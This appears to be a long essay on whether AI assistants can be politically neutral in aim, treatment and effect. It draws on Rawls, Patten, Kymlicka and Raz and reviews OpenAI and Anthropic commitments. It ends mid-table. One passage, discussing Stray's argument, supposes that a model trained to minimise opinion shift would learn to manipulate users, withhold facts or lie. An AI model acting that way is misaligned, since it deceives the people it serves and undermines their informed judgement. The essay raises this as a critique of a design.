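# Neutral aims and neutral effects: can politically neutral AI assistants avoid shifting their users' views?

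## What the dispute is about, and what "neutral" can mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are products, built on language models, that answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. People use them for homework, code and recipes, but also ask them about taxes, abortion, immigration and war. The companies that make assistants say they try to keep them politically neutral, while critics say the answers favour one side. This disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the word "neutral", which political philosophers had divided into several meanings long before AI assistants existed.

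Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether her city should cap rents. She mildly favours a cap because her rent has gone up twice in two years. The assistant replies that a cap protects sitting tenants from sudden rises and helps them stay in their homes. It adds that some landlords respond by selling or converting their flats, which leaves fewer homes to rent for newcomers, and that people who agree on both points still disagree about which matters more. It makes no recommendation, and supporters and opponents would each recognise their own case in the answer. But the tenant had never thought about newcomers, and by the end of the week she opposes the cap.

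The assistant gave both sides equal room, and nobody at the company that built it cared what she thought about rents, but she still changed her mind. If most people who start with her view already know the sitting tenant's argument and have never heard the newcomer's, the same fair answer will push most of them the same way. People who judge the assistant by how it answered, or by what its makers intended, will call it neutral, but those who judge it by its effect on tenants' views may not.

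### Procedure, aim and effect

The American philosopher John Rawls separated these meanings in Lecture V of *Political Liberalism* (1993). He was writing about the state's neutrality between what he called comprehensive doctrines, which are religious, moral and philosophical views about how to live. Rent caps are a much smaller matter, and a company is not a state. His distinctions still apply fairly easily to assistants, though the duties he attached to them might not.

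A procedure is neutral, in Rawls's sense, if one can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. A government uses a neutral procedure when it draws lots to decide the order of names on a ballot. So does a developer whose assistant writes equally long and careful persuasive essays for whichever party the user chooses.

A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine over another. Rawls's example is the schooling of children in religious sects that want to live apart from the modern world. The state may insist that these children learn their constitutional rights, including the fact that leaving the religion is not a crime. Its purpose is to prepare future citizens, not to reduce the sects' membership. Similarly, an assistant's developer is neutral in aim if it tunes the assistant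 to report the evidence on rent caps accurately and does not care whether support for caps rises or falls.

In Rawls's second wording of neutrality of aim, institutions and policies are neutral if citizens generally can endorse them as falling within a shared political conception. This depends on whether others could accept a decision, whereas the first wording concerns the intentions of the people who made it. A developer with honest intentions but an odd idea of where the political centre lies would meet the first standard and could fail the second.

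Neutrality of effect is the most demanding of the three. It requires the state to do nothing that makes people more likely to accept one view than another, unless it also takes steps to cancel or compensate for that influence. The sect's school lessons fail this test. Rawls grants that some children who learn about their rights will adopt a broader liberal outlook, and he accepts that consequence, "often with regret". The answer about rent caps also fails if the tenants who read it shift their views mostly in one direction and nothing offsets the shift.

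Klosko reports in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society* that Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory, but not neutrality of procedure or effect. Rawls gave up neutrality of effect because he thought no society could achieve it. He did not claim neutrality of procedure, because his principles of justice express moral commitments that go well beyond impartiality and consistency.

Developers have some reason to be equally modest about claiming that their procedures are neutral. Klosko points out that Rawls's rules for political argument rest on common sense and uncontroversial science, and exclude grounds many citizens would prefer, such as religious authority and the interpretation of sacred texts. An assistant that settles factual questions by consulting published research makes the same choice. The choice is defensible, and most users would probably want it, but a user who ranks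 scripture above survey data has grounds for saying that the procedure was not neutral towards her.

A German case shows how little an appeal to neutrality settles. The school authorities of Baden-Württemberg cited state neutrality when they refused to appoint a Muslim teacher who intended to wear a headscarf in class. She replied that neutrality in Germany had usually meant balancing the claims of different religions, not banning them from public life. In 2003 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that existing law contained no authoritative account of what neutrality required, and left the states to legislate. They could ban all religious symbols for teachers, allow all of them, or ban only those they judged political, sexist or fundamentalist. Critics attacked every option as non-neutral. A general ban burdens only religious teachers. General permission lets an official take a stand on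 a contested way of life in front of children. A selective ban tends to spare whatever is familiar to the majority, and some states allowed nuns to teach in habits while prohibiting headscarves. An AI developer has similar options. Its assistant can decline all political questions, answer all of them, or answer only those that someone at the company judges reasonable, and each option is open to similar objections.

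### Motives, treatment and the question "compared with what?"

Alan Patten's scheme in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) helps to distinguish the senses of neutrality. He divides policy-making into the intentions behind a policy (I), the policy itself (P) and its expected effects (E). One can look for neutrality in any of the three.

Neutrality of aim differs from neutrality of justification. A state violates neutrality of aim if it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good (a view of what makes a life worth living) more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification if its fundamental reason for the policy includes a judgement about how valuable that conception is. Rawls's theory is neutral in something like the second sense. According to *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, he justifies principles by whether people would choose them if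 they did not know their own conception of the good, so the justification does not presuppose that any such conception is true.

Patten thinks that tests of intention count too many policies as neutral. In his example, legislators don't know whether the majority religion is true, but they establish it because linking the state with the majority's faith will make the state look more legitimate and help it govern. A test of intention would count this as neutral, since their reason doesn't depend on any judgment of the religion. Yet the state now officially prefers one faith, which most people would say is clearly not neutral.

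A company that fears regulation might instruct its assistant to describe the governing party's record kindly, even though nobody at the company thinks the party is right and they would have done the same for its rivals. If a neutral motive were enough, this assistant would count as neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) includes a stricter rule that defenders of state neutrality could adopt, under which the state must also not pursue neutral ends by promoting one permissible view over another. The company fails this rule because it pursues its end by favoring one party.

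Patten's solution is to look at the policy itself, P. What he calls neutrality of treatment requires the state to help or hinder rival conceptions equally, whatever its motives and whatever happens to those conceptions as a result. Developers use "even-handedness" to mean answering requests from opposing sides with equal depth, engagement and quality, which is closer to neutrality of treatment than to the other two kinds. A reader can partly check for it by comparing the answers to two opposing requests.

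Under the last letter, E, Patten includes a condition that arguments about assistants often leave out. A policy has neutral effects only "relative to an appropriate baseline". Compared with reading nothing, the assistant moved the tenant against rent caps. If she had spent the evening on a landlords' association website instead, she might have moved further, in which case the assistant held her back. Without a baseline, we can't say how much the assistant changed her view, or perhaps even in which direction.

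Effects on individuals can also cancel out. If a hundred supporters of rent caps and a hundred opponents read the same answer, and ten on each side switch, twenty people have changed their minds but the totals have not moved. The answer was neutral in effect between the two sides. If ten supporters switch and only two opponents do, fewer people have changed their minds, but support for caps has dropped from 100 to 92. Neutrality of effect rules out net shifts like this one, but still allows people to learn from an assistant.

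Neutrality in any of these senses does not extend to every view. Rawls did not ask the state to be neutral towards doctrines that demand the repression of people on racial grounds, and Patten excludes conceptions that are hostile to other people's self-determination. Patten calls the range of views to which neutrality applies its domain, and an assistant needs one too. Few people want balance on whether slavery was acceptable, and many want it on rent caps, but people disagree about whether many other questions are still open. Deciding which views fall within the domain is a political decision, though whoever makes it may have no political aim.

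### Where an assistant's answers come from

Asking about a developer's aim requires knowing where an aim could enter the making of an assistant. The assistant's answer about rent caps comes out of several stages, rather than being written in advance, and the developer controls some stages much more than others.

Engineers first train a language model on a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and code, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word from those before it. The model learns facts and styles, but also the arguments people make about rent caps, along with some trace of how often and in what tone they make them. The developer decides what to include in the collection and what to filter out. These decisions can have a political aim, for example if someone deliberately removes one side's publications. Most filtering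 decisions have other purposes, such as removing spam and duplicates, and no one could review the political content of the whole collection page by page.

The resulting model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer tunes it to behave as the developer intends. People write examples of good answers. People or other models also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers write guidelines for this work. A guideline against volunteering opinions on contested policies is plainly an aim, and so would be a guideline to favour one party. People also make many thousands of small judgements about which answer is more helpful or better put, and they may do so without thinking about politics.

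The next stage is the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation, which users usually do not see. It may be written by the developer or by an operator, a business or organisation that builds its own service on the model. Aims are easiest to find at this stage because they are written out in ordinary language. For example, a campaign could run a service and use the system prompt to instruct the model to argue only for its candidate. That service would not be neutral, but it might still be honest if the campaign told visitors what it was doing.

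Finally, the answer depends on the user's wording. The same assistant will usually answer "Why do rent caps fail?" and "How do rent caps protect tenants?" differently. The developer has no aim regarding a particular user or her phrasing, but it does influence, mainly through post-training, how far the assistant follows the slant of a question and how far it brings in what the question left out.

For this reason, the default response, which an assistant gives when neither the user nor the operator has asked for a slant, deserves most of the attention in arguments about neutrality. A one-sided essay is little evidence of the developer's politics if a user requested it. Slant in the answer to an open question is stronger evidence, but it does not prove that the developer intended it, because it may have come from the text or from those thousands of small judgements.

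### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

Developers mostly talk about their aims and the assistant's conduct. They say they do not set out to favour a side, and that the assistant is supposed to serve both. Many critics talk about leanings, meaning answers that tend regularly towards one side. The wider worry behind both is that large numbers of users will come to think or live differently because they consulted an assistant. These are three different claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

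Evidence about aims is hard to get. It comes from guidelines, system prompts, training decisions and the testimony of the people who made them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar problem with governments, because officials' aims are "not always open to view" and officials often act from several motives at once. Some theorists therefore apply the neutrality test to the reasons officials give in public. Outsiders can do the same with a developer's published rules, but they would learn only whether the stated reasons are acceptable, not whether they were the reasons the developer acted on.

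Evidence about political leanings comes from an assistant's answers. Researchers ask it many questions, or send it paired prompts, which are two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, and look for a consistent difference. They can do this without access to the company or a theory of its motives, but they need a standard for the middle, and disputes often start over that standard. A leaning is not automatically a fault, because an accurate answer may favour one side when the facts support it.

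Neither kind of evidence shows that any user has changed her mind. Showing that requires measuring people's views before and after they use an assistant, and comparing them with similar people who did something else. This comparison measures opinion shift, which can occur whether or not the assistant has a leaning. The tenant's view shifted after an answer with no leaning. Another user might read a badly slanted answer and keep her view, either because she noticed the slant and ignored it or because her mind was already made up. A developer's aims also don't reliably determine whether its assistant has a leaning or shifts opinions. The developer could try to slant its assistant and fail, or slant it by accident.

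A developer may be right that they never told the assistant to favour anyone, and a critic may still be right that it has a political leaning. But finding a leaning does not show that the assistant has changed anyone's vote or opinion.

Even a small shift could matter, because so many people use the same few products. Aaron Chatterji, Tom Cunningham, David Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. If, purely for illustration, one in two hundred of them asked about rent caps and the answer changed the minds of one in fifty of those who asked, 70,000 people would change their minds through an effect too small for any single user to notice. A newspaper columnist can also reach millions, but rival columnists usually argue the opposite. An assistant gives broadly similar default responses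 to everyone who asks, so any influence those responses have may well be in the same direction.

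## Why philosophers gave up neutral effects, and whether their reasons apply to assistants

Rawls argues against neutrality of effect in only a few sentences of *Political Liberalism*, but he makes several separate claims, and they don't all rest on the same facts.

Rawls starts from the basic structure, his term for a society's main political, economic and social institutions taken together. People enter it at birth and most of them never leave. His first claim is that even a just basic structure influences which doctrines last and gain adherents. For example, a sect that depends on isolation will struggle over several generations in a country with free movement, secular courts and schools that mention other religions, even if nobody wishes it ill.

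Rawls's second claim is that trying to counteract the influence is futile. He does not explain why, but an example shows the difficulty. Suppose the state made up for the sect's losses by paying its missionaries. It would then be spending money to win converts for one religion, which violates neutrality of aim. Rival churches would want the same money, and the payments would have side effects that the state would also have to offset.

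Third, Rawls holds that nobody can ascertain, for political purposes, how deep the influence goes. A historian may have a good idea why a sect shrank, but before a state could compensate the sect, it would need an estimate of the influence that the sect, its rivals and the taxpayers could all accept. It can't get one, because there is no second country, identical except for its constitution, to compare with.

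If all this is right, no state could fulfil a duty to have neutral effects, and no citizen could check whether it had. Rawls therefore requires the state only to be neutral in its aims. But he shows at most that a state does not act unjustly merely because its institutions have uneven effects. Those effects may still be harmful, and a state that could easily reduce them may still have reason to do so.

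In "Liberal Individualism and Liberal Neutrality" (1989), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka reached a similar conclusion with a different argument, which Patten adopts. Kymlicka distinguished neutral consequences from neutral justification and argued against requiring neutral consequences. Freedom of speech and association lets people compare ways of life and abandon the dull ones, so unpopular ways of life lose members they would keep if the law stopped people from leaving. A fair distribution of income makes life harder for people whose idea of a good life is expensive. Liberals know this and do not think they owe compensation to those who lose out, so they can't really believe in a general duty to have neutral effects.

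Kymlicka argues that liberals should not want neutral effects, because some uneven effects come from people using freedoms they ought to have. A way to measure and offset the effects of institutions would weaken Rawls's argument that neutral effects are impossible, but it would not weaken Kymlicka's.

Joseph Raz went further than either of them. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa interprets Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as arguing that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor come close to it, because helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. Suppose a country has always sold grain to one of its two neighbours, and the neighbours go to war. If it keeps selling, it feeds one of the armies, but if it stops, it deprives that army of food it was counting on. Either choice can look neutral or partisan, depending on whether it is compared with the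 existing trade or with no trade at all.

Raz also distinguished narrow from comprehensive neutrality. Roughly, a country is narrowly neutral if it treats both sides of a war alike in things they want only because of the war, such as ammunition. It is comprehensively neutral if it treats them alike in everything that bears on the war, including grain. Raz thought only comprehensive neutrality was a proper response to a conflict. An assistant could be narrowly neutral by answering openly political questions with care. But users also ask it how prices work, why a famine happened or what a good upbringing involves, and those answers may affect their politics just as much.

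### Equal treatment as a way out

Patten agrees that neutrality shouldn't be judged by effects, because almost every policy fails that test, including freedom of religion. He also rejects intentions as the test, because it would count the official church in his example as neutral. He proposes neutrality of treatment instead, which compares what the state does to help or hinder each side, regardless of the results.

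Patten explains the difference with a philanthropist who has two good projects to support. She can divide her money so that both projects end up about equally successful, or she can give each the same sum. The two rules will usually produce different payments. The same distinction applies to a town that opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport there. Most residents who want to play prefer softball, so they get their games. The handful who prefer cricket have the same right to book the field, but there are too few of them to make up a match. Patten counts the policy as neutral, although it has helped softball a great deal and cricket hardly at all.

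A state can treat people equally in several ways. It can stay out of an area of life, as liberal states do with churches. It can provide something nearly everyone needs, such as a fire brigade that serves synagogues and bowling alleys alike. Or it can help each group separately, building a skating rink for some residents and a skateboard park for others. Similarly, developers can build an assistant that declines to discuss rent caps, gives everyone the same factual summary, or writes the best case for whichever side a user asks about.

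Critics of Patten have replied that his test has the same weakness he found in the test of intentions. Suppose a state gives every religion the same support because its legislators believe that God commands equality. The policy passes Patten's test, yet the state is acting on a religious doctrine that many citizens reject. The critics conclude that a state also needs a neutral reason for what it does. Similarly, a developer could pass the test without a neutral reason if it served left and right equally well because its managers thought all politics worthless and hoped that users would lose interest.

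Assistants raise a further difficulty, which Patten partly foresaw. He says that his test needs a measure of inputs that does not reduce to a measure of outcomes. Such a measure is easy to find for money but harder to find for arguments. An assistant can give two sides 200 words each and still serve one of them badly by choosing its weaker points. A reader can judge the quality of the points directly, by asking whether they are relevant, well supported and the ones that informed advocates would choose. But measuring an argument's strength by how many people it persuades means measuring effects again.

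### What changes when the influence comes from an assistant

Some philosophers think their colleagues dropped neutral effects too soon. Steven Wall argued this in 2001, and he notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* that defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. Even if Rawls was right about states, his argument may not apply to assistants, because its premises are partly claims about what states can do and know, and developers can do and know different things.

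His first premise applies to assistants with little change, because it requires only that some influence is unavoidable, however small. An assistant has much less influence than a basic structure, since it is one source among many and people usually consult it for a few minutes at a time. But if it explains anything about rent caps, some tenants will come away with different views. If it declines to answer, it still affects a tenant who turns to a landlords' website instead, though not one who drops the question.

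The second premise, that nobody can cancel the influence, is much weaker for assistants. A developer can change how its assistant answers, test the new version on a sample of users and then release it to everybody. It doesn't have to fund any group's efforts to win converts. There may be good reasons, such as honesty, not to cancel every influence, but a developer can't claim that trying is bound to fail.

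The third premise is the weakest when applied to assistants. A researcher can randomly assign two thousand people to talk to an assistant or read something else, and then ask both groups the same question. This provides a comparison that Rawls's state could never have. A simpler design can also detect a shift. In early 2024 Yujin Potter and colleagues asked people how they meant to vote before and after a conversation with a language model, and found a shift towards Joe Biden. The study had no comparison group that read something else, so it didn't measure the model's effect relative to another source.

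Randomised trials have limits too. Most can track people's views on only a few issues for a short time, while Rawls was thinking of whole ways of life over generations. Trials will also tend to miss effects that spread from person to person, as when a user repeats an argument to her sister. Once assistants are everywhere, the comparison group will be reading articles written with an assistant's help, so trials will understate the total effect. Rawls's premise therefore fails for an answer's immediate effect on an opinion, but it largely holds for the slow effect of assistants on how people live.

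This makes it harder for a developer to rely on its good intentions. A state has a fair excuse for ignoring its influence on a sect if it cannot know what that influence is. A developer that releases an assistant unchanged after a trial shows that it shifts users' views may still have no political aim, because foreseeing an effect is different from wanting it. But it has decided to keep the effect, and people can reasonably ask why. It could fairly reply that the assistant's answer is accurate and people changed their minds when they learned the facts, but not merely that it didn't intend the effect.

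Other differences affect whether a developer has a duty of neutrality at all. The one that most helps the developer is that an assistant does not coerce anyone. Patten's argument for neutrality depends heavily on compulsion. He imagines a local authority that spends tax money on an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care for lacrosse have to pay for other people's pastime and have less left for their own. They lose what Patten calls a fair opportunity for self-determination, the chance to pursue their own idea of a good life. A person who dislikes an assistant's answers can close the window or switch to a rival, and no one taxes her to pay for it. Patten also says that governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that "does not apply in the same way to individuals".

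The freedom to leave protects people less than it seems to, because a user will leave over slanted answers only if she notices the slant. Part of Patten's argument also doesn't depend on taxation. He points out that when a government draws some people away from a way of life, those who stay are worse off, because fewer people share the costs and their institutions weaken. If an assistant persuaded half of a small congregation to stop attending, the other half would have to keep up the building with half the money. They might never have used the assistant, in which case they couldn't protect themselves by leaving it.

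Private ownership can be used to argue both for and against a duty of neutrality. Newspapers endorse candidates, and few people think they wrong anyone by doing so, so a company that openly sold a conservative or a socialist assistant would have a reasonable defence. But voters can't remove a company's managers, who don't ordinarily have to justify their decisions in public. A company may also be neutral for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Patten's example is the United States staying neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden, which is also neutral. A developer might similarly stay neutral to keep customers in both parties, and would stop once neutrality was no longer profitable. If the developer has told its customers that the assistant is neutral, however, it has an obligation to keep its word, even if justice didn't otherwise require neutrality.

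The amount of detail in an assistant's answers mostly counts against the developer. Unlike a constitution, which influences people through incentives and examples, an assistant replies to a user's objections, in her own language and for as long as she likes. This probably makes her views more likely to shift. It also makes any shift harder for outsiders to trace, because no two users read quite the same text. But replying to users individually can also serve fairness, since the assistant can give each user an argument she has never heard.

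The last difference is that Rawls's excuse covers only some of the ways an assistant can influence its users. Rawls accepts that a sect may lose members when its children learn about constitutional rights, because the state owes children those lessons. A developer can defend the content of an accurate answer in a similar way, since a tenant who asks about rent caps should hear how they affect newcomers. But users aren't owed a particular order of arguments or a vivid example for one side. If such incidental choices shift opinion, the developer has no comparable excuse for leaving them as they are.

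### Balance has a direction

One can now state precisely what a trial would measure. Take an issue on which people's opinions have a score, and let A be an assistant and B a baseline, which is whatever people would use or read instead. Then:

effect of A relative to B = average opinion after A − average opinion after B

An assistant is neutral in effect on that issue, relative to B, if the result is zero. The definition leaves out why people changed their minds.

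Here is an invented example. Give everyone in a town a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to vote for some policy. The average is 70, so with no new information about 70% would support it. The assistant gives everybody the same answer, which is perfectly balanced. Assume that it moves each person a tenth of the way towards 50, an even split. Someone at 90 drops to 86, and someone at 20 rises to 23. The new average is

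70 + 0.1 × (50 − 70) = 68

so support falls to 68%. Relative to no information, the effect of the balanced answer is −2 points.

Real people won't all respond this way, and some may become more certain when they read the opposing case. But the assumption is plausible as a rough tendency, because most people on the majority side have heard their own arguments more often than the other side's. Under this assumption, a balanced answer favours the minority and has no effect only when opinion is evenly split. If support had started at 30%, the same answer would have raised it to 32%. To keep support at 70%, the developer would have to tilt the answer towards the majority, and so can't deliver both equal treatment and neutral effects.

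The baseline could instead be a partisan news feed that people would have read if they hadn't used the assistant, and that would have raised support to 74%. The assistant still leaves support at 68%, so its effect is now −6 points, even though its answer and people's response to it haven't changed. A supporter of the policy could say that the assistant lowered support by six points. An opponent could reply that it lowered support by two, and that the other four are points the feed would have added.

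Whether one assistant is "closer to neutral" than another also depends on the baseline. If a second assistant argued more vigorously for the policy and left support at 73%, it could be closer to neutral than the first on one baseline and further from it on another.

| | Support afterwards | Effect relative to no information (70%) | Effect relative to the partisan feed (74%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced assistant | 68% | −2 | −6 |
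| Vigorous assistant | 73% | +3 | −1 |

The balanced assistant is closer to neutral than the vigorous one if the baseline is no information, but further from neutral if the baseline is the feed. This supports Raz's doubt that one can even approximate neutrality. Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and the two remarks seem compatible, because people can rank assistants by how close each comes to having no effect only if they agree on a baseline. Without that agreement, they can still compare the assistants with each other, because the vigorous one leaves support five points higher than the balanced one under either baseline.

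A baseline of no information is simple and easy to reproduce, but few people who want to know about a policy would settle for it. What users would otherwise have read is a more realistic baseline, but it varies from person to person and changes as assistants replace older sources. Some would prefer to compare an assistant with what people would think after hearing every relevant argument, but nobody can observe that. A developer who chooses among these baselines after seeing the results can often find one that makes its product look harmless. It should therefore name the baseline before running the trial and report results against more than one.

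Conflicts between standards like this one are familiar in AI research. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) compare political neutrality with fairness in automated prediction. Mathematicians have proved that no system can meet three common definitions of fairness for several groups at once, unless it predicts perfectly or the predicted outcome is equally common in each group. Dai and Xiao call this "intra-concept inconsistency", meaning that no model can pass all of several yes-or-no tests for the same ideal except in trivial cases. They offer Rawls's three senses of neutrality as another example.

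They misquote Rawls slightly. He called neutral effects "surely impossible", not "undoubtedly impossible", and they garble his remark that it is "futile to try to counteract" the influence. These slips don't change his meaning. A larger problem is that they credit him with the view that the three senses of neutrality can't be satisfied together. Rawls claimed that neutral effects are impossible whether or not the other two senses are satisfied, and he based this on how societies work. In the fairness case, by contrast, a system can meet any one of the definitions, and the conflict between them is mathematical.

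The town example is a better parallel. Equal treatment and zero effect are each possible there, but they coincide only when opinion is evenly split, much as the fairness definitions coincide when the groups have equal rates. Two baselines that give different results also conflict, since one answer can't leave support at both 70% and 74%.

Dai and Xiao recommend that developers keep all the tests and decide how large a failure on each is tolerable. Different tests express what different people mean by a word like "fair", so dropping one would ignore what some people mean. They cite Bell and colleagues, who studied 18 real datasets and found many models that meet the conflicting fairness definitions to within small gaps. For neutrality, they rely on Fisher and colleagues, who argue that full neutrality is impossible but that developers can approximate it. This advice is sensible, but it works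 for effects only if developers state a baseline. With a three-point tolerance, the balanced assistant would pass when compared with no information and fail when compared with the partisan feed.

### Zero influence and smaller limits

If developers can measure their assistants' effects and adjust the answers, they could try to train the effects away. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes how this would work and explains why it would go wrong. A developer would run a persuasion experiment many times while varying the model's settings, and treat any shift in voting intentions as an error to reduce, until the model had almost no effect on how anyone intended to vote. Developers already use the same kind of process to tune models to give answers that people rate as helpful.

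Stray objects that a model trained this way would learn to manipulate users into keeping their views, even if the developer had set out to respect their independence. People sometimes change their minds because they have come across a good argument or a fact they didn't know. The training counts that as an error, just as it would if they had fallen for a trick, so the model would learn to prevent changes of mind whatever their cause. It might argue with a user who was starting to have doubts, leave out information that would have settled the matter, or lie.

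He compares this with a problem in robotics that Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016. They wanted robots to do their tasks without side effects, such as knocking over a vase. One could penalise a robot for any difference between the room's present and initial states, but the robot would then also resist changes it hadn't caused, including those made by people in the room.

The argument succeeds against the proposal as Stray describes it, and it fits Kymlicka's point about states. People who are free and informed will normally change some of their beliefs, and an institution would be worse if it prevented this. Stray concludes that a shift towards one candidate is not in itself evidence of bias. The shift may be legitimate if better arguments persuaded people, but not if the assistant left out important facts or perspectives.

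Other proposals can withstand that objection, though, and they differ in what they count as influence. Amodei and colleagues themselves called the simple penalty "very naive". A developer could compare a user's opinion with the one she would have reached without the assistant, rather than the one she started with. Training on that comparison would not reward a model for resisting when a friend or a newspaper changed her mind. It would still reward withholding anything new, so Stray's objection would apply to what the model left out, but no longer to its countering other people's arguments.

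The developer could instead penalise only net shifts. Any number of people could then change their minds, provided that about as many moved each way. This might do little harm when the considerations are fairly even. But when new evidence clearly favours one side, an honest answer will move more people towards that side, and the model could cancel the shift only by playing down the evidence or overstating the opposing case. Stray's argument is strongest in such cases. It has less force on questions like rent caps, where people who agree on the facts still weigh them differently.

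A more modest proposal makes zero influence a tie-breaker. The developer first requires answers to be accurate, relevant and complete enough for the question. Many answers will meet that standard, because a writer can order and phrase the same facts differently. Among those answers, the developer prefers the one that shifts opinion least relative to a stated baseline. An answer that hides a fact to reduce its influence fails the first requirement. A developer could also limit the means of influence instead of its amount, for instance by forbidding flattery, invented urgency and unrequested advice on how to vote. Stray's argument doesn't apply to such a rule, because a user with a good reason to change her mind doesn't need these tactics to do so.

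These limits would leave much of an assistant's influence in place. The tenant would still learn about newcomers and might still turn against the cap, and on Stray's view nobody should want to stop her. But suppose a trial compared two answers containing the same facts, and support for the cap ended up three points lower when the answer began with the newcomers than when it began with the sitting tenants. The developer could have the assistant choose the order at random for each user. That would roughly halve the shift compared with always starting with the newcomers, and users would still learn everything they needed to know.

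## What developers promise and what governments require

Most of the promises developers publish about political answers concern the company's aims or the way its assistant answers. A few concern what happens to users, and these are harder to interpret and to keep.

### OpenAI: no agenda, and objectivity by default

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out rules for how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, describes a reorganisation around five values, including human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version keeps the rule on objectivity.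 Users and businesses may explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model must not assume they want this based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section headed "Don't have an agenda", under which a model must never attempt to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). This rule is about aims, so a model that shifted opinion by accident would not break it. But OpenAI also lists forms that steering can take, including hiding relevant facts, emphasising some viewpoints selectively and refusing to discuss controversial topics. A reader can look for all of these in an answer without knowing anybody's motives.

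The document's next rule is that, on topics with several perspectives, the model should present the strongest arguments for each significant position and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Positions therefore need not get equal attention, and the rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If most economists in a country oppose rent caps and most voters favour them, a model that went by economists' views would give the case for caps less room than one that went by voters' views. OpenAI also limits where the rule applies. The model should take no stance on whether euthanasia should be legal, but should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

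A stricter rule on persuasion, which neither users nor businesses can override, forbids the model from producing content "specifically designed to manipulate" the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The model may write a candidate's speech to the general public, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The rule depends on what the content is designed to do and to whom, so it would apply the same way even if the speech moved thousands of voters and the letter none.

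In March 2026, OpenAI made a narrower promise about its own conduct, saying it will never use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in its own products, such as ChatGPT (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). This promise is purely about aim, so a badly worded system message that slanted the answers by mistake would not break it.

Some of OpenAI's other rules do concern effects. By default, the model must not withhold information when that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Outside businesses' customisations in ChatGPT must not introduce omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the 2026 value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. All of these protect a user's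 ability to reach an opinion, whatever that opinion is. If every tenant who asked about rent caps understood the subject better and then turned against the caps, OpenAI would have kept these promises, even though the assistant's effect was far from neutral.

OpenAI turned its principles into a test that does not measure whether ChatGPT changes users' political views. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by promising that ChatGPT should have no political bias "in any direction", then defines five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the slant of the user's question, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. A grader can identify each kind by reading the question and the answer.

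### Anthropic's traits and the word "unduly"

Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises even-handedness. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists six ideal behaviours, most of which concern how Claude treats political views. When asked, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, well enough that people who hold them would recognise them as their own. It should offer several perspectives where people don't agree on the facts or the morals, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and avoid giving its political opinions unless someone asks.

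Anthropic also published seven character traits, written in the first person, and has used some of them in training since early 2024. The traits are more varied. In one, which is about aim, Claude says it is not its place "to try to influence the views" of the people it talks to about sensitive topics. Another is about treatment and has Claude respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. A third has Claude try to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This trait is about how the answers look to a reader, and an answer with a slant too subtle to notice would satisfy it.

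One trait is plainly about effects, since it rules out rhetoric that "could unduly alter people's political views", along with rhetoric that sows division or serves political advertising or propaganda. The word "could" makes this a rule about risk, so Claude can break it even if no reader changes her mind. But the rule covers only rhetoric. The tenant who asked about rent caps changed her mind because of a fact about newcomers in a plainly worded answer, which few people would call rhetoric.

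The meaning depends mostly on "unduly", which implies that altering people's views is sometimes acceptable. The word could refer to the size of the shift, so that an answer would be a violation if it moved too many people too far. Anthropic would then need a threshold and a baseline, and it would have to count even an honest report of strong new evidence as a violation if the resulting shift exceeded the threshold. "Unduly" could instead refer to the means of persuasion, such as flattery or fear. This reading fits the references to propaganda and advertising, and a tester could check for such methods by reading answers. But it would allow a large shift in one direction caused by innocent choices of wording.

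On a third reading, a shift is undue when it goes further than the evidence and arguments justify. This is close to Stray's view that people may properly change their minds when they hear better arguments. Most people would probably want "undue" to mean this, but this reading is hard to apply to questions like rent caps, which evidence alone can't settle.

Anthropic does not define what makes a shift undue, but it hints at an answer when it explains why even-handedness matters. It objects to models that "unfairly advantage certain views" by arguing more persuasively for one side or refusing to engage with the other. If that is what makes a shift undue, the trait is mostly a rule about how models treat different views, and the reason for the rule is the effect of that treatment. Anthropic gave another reason based on effects in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Because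 Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

| Developer | Commitment | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Never try to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own | Aim |
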